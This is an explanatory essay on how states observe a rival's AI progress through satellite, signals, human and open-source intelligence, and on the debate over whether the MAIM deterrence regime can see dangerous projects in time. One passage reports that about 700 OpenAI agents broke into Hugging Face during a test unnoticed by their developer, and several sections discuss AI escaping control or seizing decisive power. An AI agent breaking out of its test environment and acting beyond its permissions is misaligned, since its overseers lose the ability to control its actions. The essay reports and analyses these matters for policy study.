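# Observing a rival's AI progress through intelligence and technical monitoring

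## What there is to observe, and how states observe it

A state monitors a rival's AI progress to learn how far the rival has got in building advanced AI and whether any of its projects poses a threat. The main targets are dangerous AI projects, which are those the monitoring state believes could give their owner decisive power or escape their owner's control. The definition depends on the monitoring state's belief because that state will act on it, correct or not. Some dangerous projects may also be covert, meaning that the owner hides their existence or scale from other states. Others may be public, such as one a company announces in a press release, and some covert projects may be harmless.

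Timing matters as much as discovery. A state that learns of a rival's project early can negotiate, speed up its own work or threaten sabotage, as in the proposed deterrence regime known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). All of these options may be gone if it learns late.

Both leading AI powers have stated their concern in writing. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) calls China the most capable competitor in AI and judges that China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. It credits China with a sizeable talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and growing partnerships abroad, all of which are inputs. The AI section of the published assessment does not estimate how capable any Chinese system is or mention any particular laboratory or data centre, though the agencies may have estimates they did not publish.

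The Chinese counterpart is an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in a magazine of China's internet regulator. Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). He singled out two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new phase of automated cyber conflict, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*中國國安部長：AI有影響中國政治安全及洩密風險*). He also wants a supervision platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning, and more research into where AI development is heading, according to China Daily (*Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflects private thinking inside Xi Jinping's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's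 visit to Washington*).

The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* puts political control first among the concerns in Chen's article, ahead of foreign threats and strategic rivalry. The early warning he asks for seems to be at least as much about AI inside China as about American laboratories. Still, the minister in charge of China's foreign spying now treats AI as a matter for his service, as his American counterparts do.

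### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier project is one that builds AI systems at or near the best in the world. It needs chips, buildings, power and cooling, and staff, which all have a physical presence, as well as data, algorithms and model weights, which are only information.

The chips, called accelerators, are specialised processors for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Analysts convert the many types into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how states might enforce AI agreements, notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth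 memory the chips need, and that ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced production.

A large project gathers its chips in data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts of power with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them therefore draws about 100 megawatts, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator removes with chillers, fans and cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

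Staff are physical too, in that they commute, travel and change employers, but their value lies in what they know. The data are files containing text, images, computer code and records of experts at work. The algorithms are the methods and programs that turn data and computing power into a trained model, and an important one may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Better algorithms let a project get more capability from the same chips, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency. The weights are the numbers that training produces and are in effect the finished product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the weights has the system, and the owner's copy stays in place.

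Intelligence officers look for signatures, which are physical or documentary traces that give an activity away, such as heat, power draw or a purchase record. An AI project's physical parts, such as its chips and power supply, produce signatures for as long as the project runs. Its data and algorithms produce very few, and a visitor could walk through the machine hall without learning anything about them. This makes the project's progress hard to judge, because the chips and power supply limit what it can do, but the data and algorithms largely determine what it gets out of them.

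Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training could let several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips, at separate sites, carry out a large training run together. This is partly why they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres.

### How states collect intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), in *What is Intelligence?*, sorts American collection into six disciplines: imagery, measurement and signature, signals, human, open-source and geospatial intelligence. Geospatial intelligence mostly combines imagery with other information about places, which leaves five separate methods. Arms control has an older term, national technical means, that spans more than one of these methods. It refers to the satellites and sensors a state uses to monitor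 another on its own, without the other's consent.

Satellite images taken over a year can show an operator clearing the ground, building halls and a substation, and installing rows of cooling units. From these, an analyst can estimate the site's power supply and so the number of chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, and concludes that even there, satellite imagery combined with supply chain monitoring would probably be a powerful way to track construction.

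Measurement and signature intelligence covers the other physical traces, and heat is the most useful of these here. An infrared sensor can help distinguish a working data centre from an empty shell. According to the same study, thermal detection is likely to work only on underwater data centres that are running and lie in very shallow or calm water. Microphones might pick up the sound of the machinery instead, but how much they would add depends on the inspection rights an agreement grants.

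Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic emissions. A related method, cyber intrusion, involves breaking into a network and copying what is stored there. These methods can let an agency read a laboratory's internal messages or training logs, which satellites cannot photograph. The same access can also be used for theft. The Los Angeles Times reports that American officials have evidence that groups linked to China have been trying to steal or copy the leading American models. Copying does not always require a break-in, because a developer can train its own model on another model's answers.

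A human source is a person with inside access who passes information out, whether a recruited agent, a defector or a whistleblower. In AI, this could be an engineer who tells a foreign embassy what her laboratory is training and how well it performs. According to ODNI, most human intelligence is collected by people who work openly, such as military attachés, rather than through espionage of this kind. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff as likely to be effective, because people can provide information about almost any kind of claim, from chip production to the behaviour of a model. They assume a treaty under which governments permit such contacts, which is much easier than recruiting someone inside a guarded laboratory.

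Open sources are materials that anyone may read or buy. The research institute Epoch AI used building permits, company documents and commercial satellite images to catalogue frontier data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The figure is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites, so it is a poor guide to what an intelligence service could find. Ownership is evidently easier to trace than location, since Epoch linked 15.7 million of the chips to a company.

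*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists social media posts, news reports and suppliers' records, which are useful because a data centre contains many specialised components besides its chips. It says such methods would be less effective against a site that is well hidden, for example underwater, and whose operators keep strict security. States also see the use of open sources as a threat. According to China Daily, Chen's article accuses foreign intelligence agencies of using web crawlers and data mining to gather key national data and trade secrets.

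### Three questions, in order

An observer has to establish whether a large facility exists, then what its owner uses it for, and then how capable the resulting systems are. Scher and Thiergart divide the checking of an AI treaty along similar lines: find the computing hardware, verify that nobody is using it for a forbidden training run, and verify that tests of a model's abilities are genuine. Most methods require the analyst to find the facility first, though a well-placed human source might describe a model's abilities without knowing which building it runs in.

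In an invented example, Norvia is monitoring its rival, Meridia. Over fourteen months, Norvia's satellites photograph a building site in the Meridian countryside, where the substation and cooling units suggest a power supply of about 100 megawatts. Infrared images then show the halls giving off heat, and customs records point to a large delivery of AI chips. Norvia's analysts reasonably conclude that Meridia is operating a data centre with about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

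They can even work out a ceiling on what it could train. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. If the operator achieves 40 per cent of that in practice (an assumption) and devotes every chip to a single run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is the most training compute the site could deliver in the period under these assumptions, and it may deliver none. The chips could be answering questions from millions of Meridian chatbot users, training a new model, or running thousands of copies of an existing model that do AI research. In each case, the site draws power and gives off heat. The pattern of power use might differ somewhat between these uses, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption could reliably reveal what chips are doing when a well-resourced state wants to mislead the observer.

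Now suppose Norvia is lucky enough to learn from a technician that the site is training a new model. The model might be mediocre or the best in the world, depending on data and algorithms the technician has never seen. Norvia cannot test it because Meridia has not released it.

American analysts of China already face a version of this problem. Public estimates put Chinese open models roughly three to seven months behind the best American systems, but Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that are not publicly available. He thinks the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

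Even a spy inside the company that owns an AI system may not learn what the system is doing, because the company may not know. The Los Angeles Times reported that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and that OpenAI did not know they had got out until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Until then, a spy among OpenAI's executives could not have reported the break-in.

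### Errors and warning time

Observers can mistake a safe project for a dangerous one (a false positive) or fail to notice a dangerous one (a false negative). A false positive could lead a government to sabotage a chatbot service. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and false positives accumulate quickly when dangerous projects are rare.

Suppose Meridia has 200 large data centres, two of which house dangerous projects. Norvia's analysts flag a dangerous site 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5 per cent of the time. On average, they will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so any given alarm has about a 15 per cent chance of being right. Norvia could demand stronger evidence before flagging a site. If that lowered the false alarm rate to 1 per cent and the detection rate to 60 per cent, an alarm would be right about 38 per cent of the time,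 but the chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous projects would rise from 19 to 64 per cent (treating the two detections as independent).

Warning time is the time between a state's detection of a rival's project and the moment when action would come too late. For the Meridian data centre, we can take that moment to be the end of the training run, when Meridia can copy the weights to another site and the loss of the building no longer matters much. Norvia first photographed the site in January of one year, and the run lasts from mid-March to late June of the next, so the warning time counted from the photograph is more than seventeen months. But the photograph showed only a building site, and Norvia had no reason to think the project was dangerous until the technician talked at the beginning of May. Counted from then, the warning time is less than two months, in which Norvia's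 government has to decide whether it believes the technician, choose a response and carry it out.

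## The view that a dangerous project can be seen in time

Warning time matters most to people who want to base a deterrence regime on it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed such a regime, called MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might use cyberattacks, disable the power plant that supplies a data centre or, in the extreme case, fire missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect great powers to threaten such sabotage whether or not anyone advises it, and they recommend ways to make the threats less likely to start a war.

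The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, and a country knows when it is under nuclear attack. Under MAIM, sabotage has to come before any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, so they need to learn of it while they can still disable it. The project's owner also has to expect them to learn of it in time, since a state that is confident it can hide its work has little reason to hold back.

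Hendrycks and Khoja most want rivals to watch for an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. They consider it the most likely route to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a laboratory going from about 200 human researchers to 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. A state that controlled the resulting AI might neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, but losing control of it would endanger everybody.

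This is harder to spot than a new building, because a laboratory could begin a recursion on chips it already has and may hand over the research to AI gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages are arguably already visible in how much AI engineering coding agents do.

### The argument as a set of premises

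Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay in reply to critics of MAIM, and Khoja has suggested that it may argue for AI deterrence better than the original paper did. Its argument for visibility has five premises.

| Premise | Dispute that attacks it |
|---|---|
| A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. | Whether a state can acquire chips that nobody has counted, or manage with fewer by using better algorithms |
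| Its data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily. | Whether a state can bury or disguise a data centre, or spread the work over many small ones |
| Laboratory security is weak enough for a capable state to get in. | Whether human sources and cyber espionage will still work once laboratories protect themselves better |
| Intelligence services already have the mandate and the motive to look. | Whether services with the same motive found secret nuclear programmes in time |
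| The step from recursion to superintelligence takes long enough for rivals to respond. | How fast a state could complete a capability dash |

If all five hold, a capable state that looks for a rival's dangerous project should find it early enough to act. The argument also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that analysts will understand what they have found. The dispute over judging use and capability from outside is about this assumption. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they expect governments to disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

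### Hardware that is hard to hide

Hendrycks put the price of an AI chip at $30,000 or more in March 2025. At that price, the 100,000 chips in the Meridian data centre would cost at least $3 billion, excluding the building and substation. Spending on this scale involves lenders, builders, equipment makers and a power company, all of which keep records. The chips' supply chain is so fragile that Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block it for months or years, and having so few links also makes it easier to monitor.

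Hendrycks and Khoja claim that data centres of this size give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground to escape conventional attack. Their claim is about surviving a strike, but it also bears on detection, because satellites can photograph a building that has to stay on the surface. In the interview, Hendrycks said that nobody could run a secret Manhattan Project today, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing.

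Hendrycks's trillion-dollar example is an easy case to detect. A trillion dollars is more than 300 times the cost of Meridia's chips, and a site costing only a few billion would be much less conspicuous. When his interviewer, Kevin Frazier, suggested digging the data centre into a mountain, Hendrycks conceded that "there are some disanalogies" and moved on to dual-use technology without explaining why hiding it there would fail.

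Scher and Thiergart's work on verifying AI agreements gives the premise better support. They rate detecting data centres by satellite, in both visible light and infrared, as highly feasible, and think states could have it working within a year. A running data centre's chips and cooling work constantly, so it may stay in a narrow temperature range all day, which can help reveal it. They add that intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, which partly answers Frazier. But they doubt that observers can use satellite images to tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Detecting hardware therefore gives an observer a list of suspicious sites, but the observer needs access to the laboratories to shorten it.

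### Laboratories that are easy to enter

Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" and believe that well-resourced states can obtain their information. In the interview, Hendrycks said an intelligence service could use a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, to break into Slack, the messaging service where laboratory staff discuss their work. He thought this would expose nearly everything going on at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and that a similar flaw in the iPhone would let a service spy on a few key decision-makers. He also said that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at these companies, and that the Chinese state could pressure them through their families or when they visit home, though he was careful not to claim that any of them are spies.

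Hendrycks did not cite an actual break-in, so this is an expert's judgement of what a state could do. If he is right, such access would help with both problems the Norvian analysts faced. If the analysts had been reading Meridia's internal messages, they might have learned of the planned training run at the start of January, which would have given them nearly six months' warning instead of less than two.

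It would help with false alarms as well. Suppose Norvia follows up its 1.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones by breaking into the network at every flagged site, and that this second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It confirms 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the harmless ones, which leaves

1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 correct alarms and 9.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5 false ones.

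An alarm that passes both checks is right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when only the first check is used. But requiring both checks raises the chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous projects from 19 to 34 per cent. The improvement in accuracy is probably the best reason to take the optimistic view seriously, since no single method has to be very good if several fail for different reasons. The calculation would not hold if a rival planted false messages to match a decoy building, because both checks would then be wrong together.

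The laboratories Hendrycks described are all American, except Google DeepMind, which is American-owned. He called the United States "basically an open book" and doubted that China needs to spy more than it does, but he thought the United States should get better at spying on foreign projects. His evidence that China can see American work is therefore much stronger than his evidence that the United States can see Chinese work, although MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries.

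The premise may also stop holding as security improves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect security standards to rise generally and to be much higher at large, state-backed projects. The American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 is already a step in that direction. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

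Hendrycks doubts that efforts like this will get far soon. He argued that securing a laboratory against a superpower would take many years and make it less competitive, because it would have to require security clearances and dismiss its Chinese staff, and would lose much of its workforce. He also thinks it would make the world less stable, and MAIM's recommendations include not hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. Weak security is therefore partly a prediction and partly a policy, and a government that fears the theft of its model weights would find that policy hard to accept.

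### Motive and time

Hendrycks and Khoja think the willingness to look is the easy part. They write that intelligence officers "do not need much excuse to spy on rival AI development", because spying on a rival's technology is their job even when little is at stake. The published record mostly supports this. Section 1535 of the same defence act sets up a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials, which must examine where America's adversaries are heading in advanced AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that this includes any attempt to build artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives 1 April 2026 as the deadline for setting up the committee and 31 January 2027 for its report to Congress. Drafts of the next year's act again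 include provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, suggests that China is also willing to look.

People who want to stop superintelligence altogether make the same assumption about states' motives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes, does not require members to spy on one another, on the reasoning that a superintelligence project would be so grave a threat that every state already has a strong incentive to watch for one. According to the notes, states may still struggle to detect secret work even with national technical means, especially inside military facilities, so the notes recommend whistleblowers as an additional source.

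Of their premises, Hendrycks and Khoja defend the one about time most briefly. They say most projections put the period from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, not the days or weeks that critics fear, and they think this gives rivals plenty of time. If it does not, they would have states agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins, such as limits that a project would cross before any recursion began. An earlier red line gives rivals more time, but observers then have to recognise the danger from weaker evidence.

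### Delaney's argument about China

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and his colleague Peter Wildeford had criticised MAIM. In a later article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney rebuilt the argument from the strongest reasons he could find on each side, though he notes that he does not endorse all of them. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China has to notice a dangerous American project.

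Delaney argues that analysts should assume China's beliefs about American AI will stay fairly close to the truth, because China has a clear strategic interest in tracking it and advanced espionage and analysis capabilities, and American projects probably will not be secure enough to keep China out. He also expects an intelligence explosion to be slow enough for China to notice. If it went too fast, China might be caught off guard, and if it went too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Between those extremes, over months to years, China would probably have time to see the trend and respond.

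Delaney then gives reasons why China might be surprised anyway. More of its influential figures seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might put its effort into other designs while the American approach succeeds. Its spies could also report accurately on American laboratories while its leaders misjudge what the technology will do. A large algorithmic breakthrough could produce a sudden jump, although he thinks that would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

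Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. He gives about 60 per cent each to China then sabotaging American AI enough to delay it by six months, and to the United States backing down, which makes roughly 25 per cent for the whole sequence. The 70 per cent combines whether China would detect a secret project, whether superintelligence would really give one country such dominance, and whether Chinese leaders would believe it.

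The assumption that an intelligence service is competent is more useful to its rivals than to its own government. An American planner considering a secret race would be wise to assume that China will find out, because being wrong could lead to war. Chinese leaders cannot rely on the same assumption, since they need to know whether their service has found everything. The American planner's caution can be enough to deter him, but if he decides to take the risk, deterrence depends on what China has actually seen.

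### What the authors concede

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that finding a large data centre is not enough, because states also need to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that merely run consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede a point made in critiques such as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that poor visibility could push states into attacking too early or on bad information, but they attribute this risk to the race to superintelligence and not to MAIM.

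Their remedy is for rivals to show each other more. In the interview, Hendrycks compared this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed observation flights over one another's territory because some secrets made everyone less safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes ways to verify where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An AI inspector could in principle examine a laboratory's records and report only whether the laboratory had broken a rule, so the owner would not have to reveal its methods to a foreign government.

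Hendrycks and Khoja present these measures as a later stage. The simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty and rely on what states can find out for themselves, while the more stable forms include verification. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. So even on the most confident view, spying has to work well enough to make the threat believable until inspections begin.

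## The view that observation will fail when it matters

Several critics of MAIM doubt that spying can work that well. Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case in a guest commentary for AI Frontiers in August 2025. He accepts that great powers will watch each other's AI projects but expects both the United States and China to misread what they see, even if they know what to look for and have the resources to look.

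Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold and other critics the following month. They argue in places that observation would work, and elsewhere that poor observation is a problem in any race to superintelligence. The second argument may defend their policy, but it does not help an analyst observe a rival's progress.

### What each mistake would cost

In Arnold's example of a false positive, American analysts notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. In his example of a false negative, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model architecture (the basic design of an AI system), and China reaches superintelligence first.

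A state that fears its rival is close can attack or wait for better information. An attack may stop the project if the rival was close, at the risk of retaliation, but if the rival was not close, the attack starts a needless conflict. Waiting does little harm if the rival was not close, but if it was, the state may not get a second chance to stop it. Arnold fears that leaders will prefer to attack, because retaliation might be less bad for them than permanent domination. Each side also knows that the other reasons this way, so both have a motive to strike first.

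A small calculation shows how weak the evidence could be. Suppose Norvia has one last chance to act against Meridia and that its sabotage would succeed. Let *C* be the cost of the conflict that follows, *D* the loss if Meridia comes to dominate, and *p* the chance that Norvia's alarm is right. Attacking costs *C* and waiting costs *pD* on average, so attacking looks better whenever

*p* > *C*/*D*.

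If Norvia's leaders think domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict, they should attack whenever the chance of domination is above 10 per cent. The Norvian alarm that was right 15 per cent of the time would be enough to justify an attack, although 85 per cent of the attacks it prompted would hit harmless projects.

### Poor proxies, fast progress and many laboratories

Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. First, he thinks MAIM relies too heavily on measuring computing power, chips and data centres, which may be a poor guide to how close a project is to superintelligence. New algorithms, new architectures and more efficient learning from data could matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials because its developers needed much less money and infrastructure than their American rivals. He would keep counting chips but also track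 these other advances, along with talent and energy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sudden breakthroughs are a danger of any race. That is probably true, but it gives no reason to think a foreign analyst can spot a new algorithm. The high price of frontier hardware only helps the analyst identify which buildings to watch.

MAIM needs time between the first signs of a breakthrough and the moment it becomes decisive. Arnold also worries that rapid progress could make this period too short for anyone to get a clear understanding of what is happening. On this point Hendrycks and Khoja do argue that observation can work, because they expect the step from recursion to superintelligence to take months to years. But as with the Meridian data centre, the useful warning time starts only when an observer recognises what is happening.

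A long transition may also be dangerous in itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on this. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from a drawn-out period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, since it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, states could also misjudge a rival during the months that Hendrycks and Khoja count as time to respond.

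The third difficulty is the number of places to watch. Arnold, in his AI Frontiers commentary, counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in allied European countries, many with more than one site. He thinks China has the easier task, because security at Western laboratories is lax. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which helps American analysts, but Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. The companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on demand, and the government can watch its citizens with few restrictions.

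Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI-assisted verification could help in the "far future", when AI development might be less centralised. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recent research gives an "early yet promising picture" of how verification might work, and that states could build up transparency over time. This is a reason to expect better observation later, but it does not answer Arnold's objection that the tools do not exist now.

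### Spying that makes matters worse

The last problem Arnold raises is that spying can itself cause a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some espionage, but botched missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation. He doubts that today's rivals would accept as much, partly because an agent who can monitor a laboratory can often steal from it too.

Arnold also expects states to hide their progress and spread false information about it. China, for example, might pretend to be less advanced than it is, which he considers rational because it would help China avoid sabotage. The United States could also hide its progress. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which Washington would harden its AI projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack on them, and deliberately make it hard for China to judge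 how advanced they were. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements.

The defence that every race suffers from poor visibility is weakest on secrecy, because MAIM may worsen the visibility it depends on. States would keep secrets in any race, but a threat to sabotage advanced projects gives them one more reason to make a project look ordinary. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that a rival that hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency would confirm its belligerent intentions. Their answer works for concealment that others can see, such as a refused inspection or a fortified building, but not for a laboratory that publishes its second-best results while withholding its best, because other states would see nothing to object to.

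### Red lines that nobody can monitor

A red line is a threshold that triggers a response from the deterring state. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined MAIM's red lines in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI favours halting the development of superintelligence. Three of his seven conditions for successful deterrence concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly.

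Abecassis objects that an intelligence recursion, the red line Hendrycks has proposed, is about the latest point at which a state could react. A company may acceptably sell AI that writes software on its own, but that AI could be a short step from a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. A laboratory can also approach the line so gradually that no single step justifies an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. If Meridia's AI systems did 60 per cent of the research in March, 65 per cent in April and 70 per cent in May, Norvia would find it hard to say which month was the provocation, even with perfect information.

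Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, would catch ordinary commercial products, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding flaws in software. They can also extend its abilities after testing it, by training it further or giving it tools and software for working on long tasks. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, perhaps from stolen messages in which the developers are guessing too.

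Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws with words like "reasonable" still constrain people. States could clarify their lines through continuing talks or, if talks failed, early and limited sabotage. Delaney gives a similar example. No published rule specifies exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but the possibility of being shot down still deters Russia.

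These examples address the objection about communication but not the one about monitoring. The United States would notice if its power grid went down, and NATO can track a jet on radar. In both cases the facts are fairly clear and only the response is uncertain. But a state that threatens to respond to a recursion may not know whether one has happened. Vagueness could still deter an owner up to a point, since he may be unsure how much his rivals know, but it would not help the rivals decide when to act.

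Abecassis also argues that the plan to obtain inspections through threats is circular. To threaten sabotage if a rival crosses a particular line, a state must be able to see when that happens, which requires the inspections. It could instead threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI, which MIRI's analysis compares to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage, but this solves the problem only if espionage alone can show when the line is crossed, so their reply depends on their belief that laboratories are easy to enter.

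Abecassis is pessimistic about only some kinds of observation. He would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accept that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Arnold's objection that hardware is a poor guide to progress does not rule this out, because a state that capped a rival's hardware would not need to know how capable its models were. It might, however, have to lower the cap as algorithms improved.

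### Going to war on doubtful evidence

Within days of the MAIM proposal, RAND, an American research organisation, published a critique by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They warned that states might attack prematurely on poor intelligence. Nobody would know when the critical moment had come, so each side would study the other almost to the point of paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr added that he could hardly imagine intelligence on a rival's progress being reliable enough to justify starting a war.

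If leaders refuse to fight on doubtful evidence, nobody will believe their threats, but if they do fight on it, they will often be wrong. Which happens depends largely on the ratio *C*/*D*. Mazarr has two reasons to put it high. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, which makes an attack extremely dangerous. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate. Arnold takes sudden domination much more seriously, which makes the ratio low and means leaders would attack on weaker evidence.

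Leaders' beliefs about the ratio matter more than its true value. Mazarr concedes this, and Karl Mueller, another of the RAND critics, makes it central to his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, the fear that a rival's AI was about to do so could motivate an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself, and add that MAIM would make mistakes less harmful, because a state would begin with minor sabotage and escalate only if the rival carried on. But a milder first step lowers *C*, which also lowers the evidence a state needs before taking it, so there might be more mistaken attacks, though each would be less serious.

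It is also uncertain whether states would make the same threats in every race. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits that the two trust each other too little for promises alone to suffice. He would combine the promises with better defences against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. A state that expects to survive a surprise can risk ignoring a doubtful alarm. Mazarr still wants the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI, but his plan would suffer less if that intelligence were wrong.

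### Recognising the threshold

Iskander Rehman, the third RAND critic, later wrote an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point on what he calls threshold observability. He doubts the common assumption that a great power will be able to identify the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. He cites the surprise over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and, more recently, over DeepSeek.

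Rehman contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials would not believe their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw further evidence. He expects no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence, and thinks people may take a long time to agree that it has arrived. An agency could therefore collect the right information and still fail to convince its government in time.

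Wildeford and Delaney have a similar doubt about leaders. Training AI is a normal activity today and firing missiles at data centres is not, so a government would need great confidence that AI was a decisive weapon before it risked war. They add that an AI project may be much harder to see than a missile launch because developers might hide or disperse it, and that even if developers worked in the open, a rival might be unable to judge what their system could do in an attack.

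Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. But MAIM requires states to act first, so visibility matters more to it than to nuclear deterrence.

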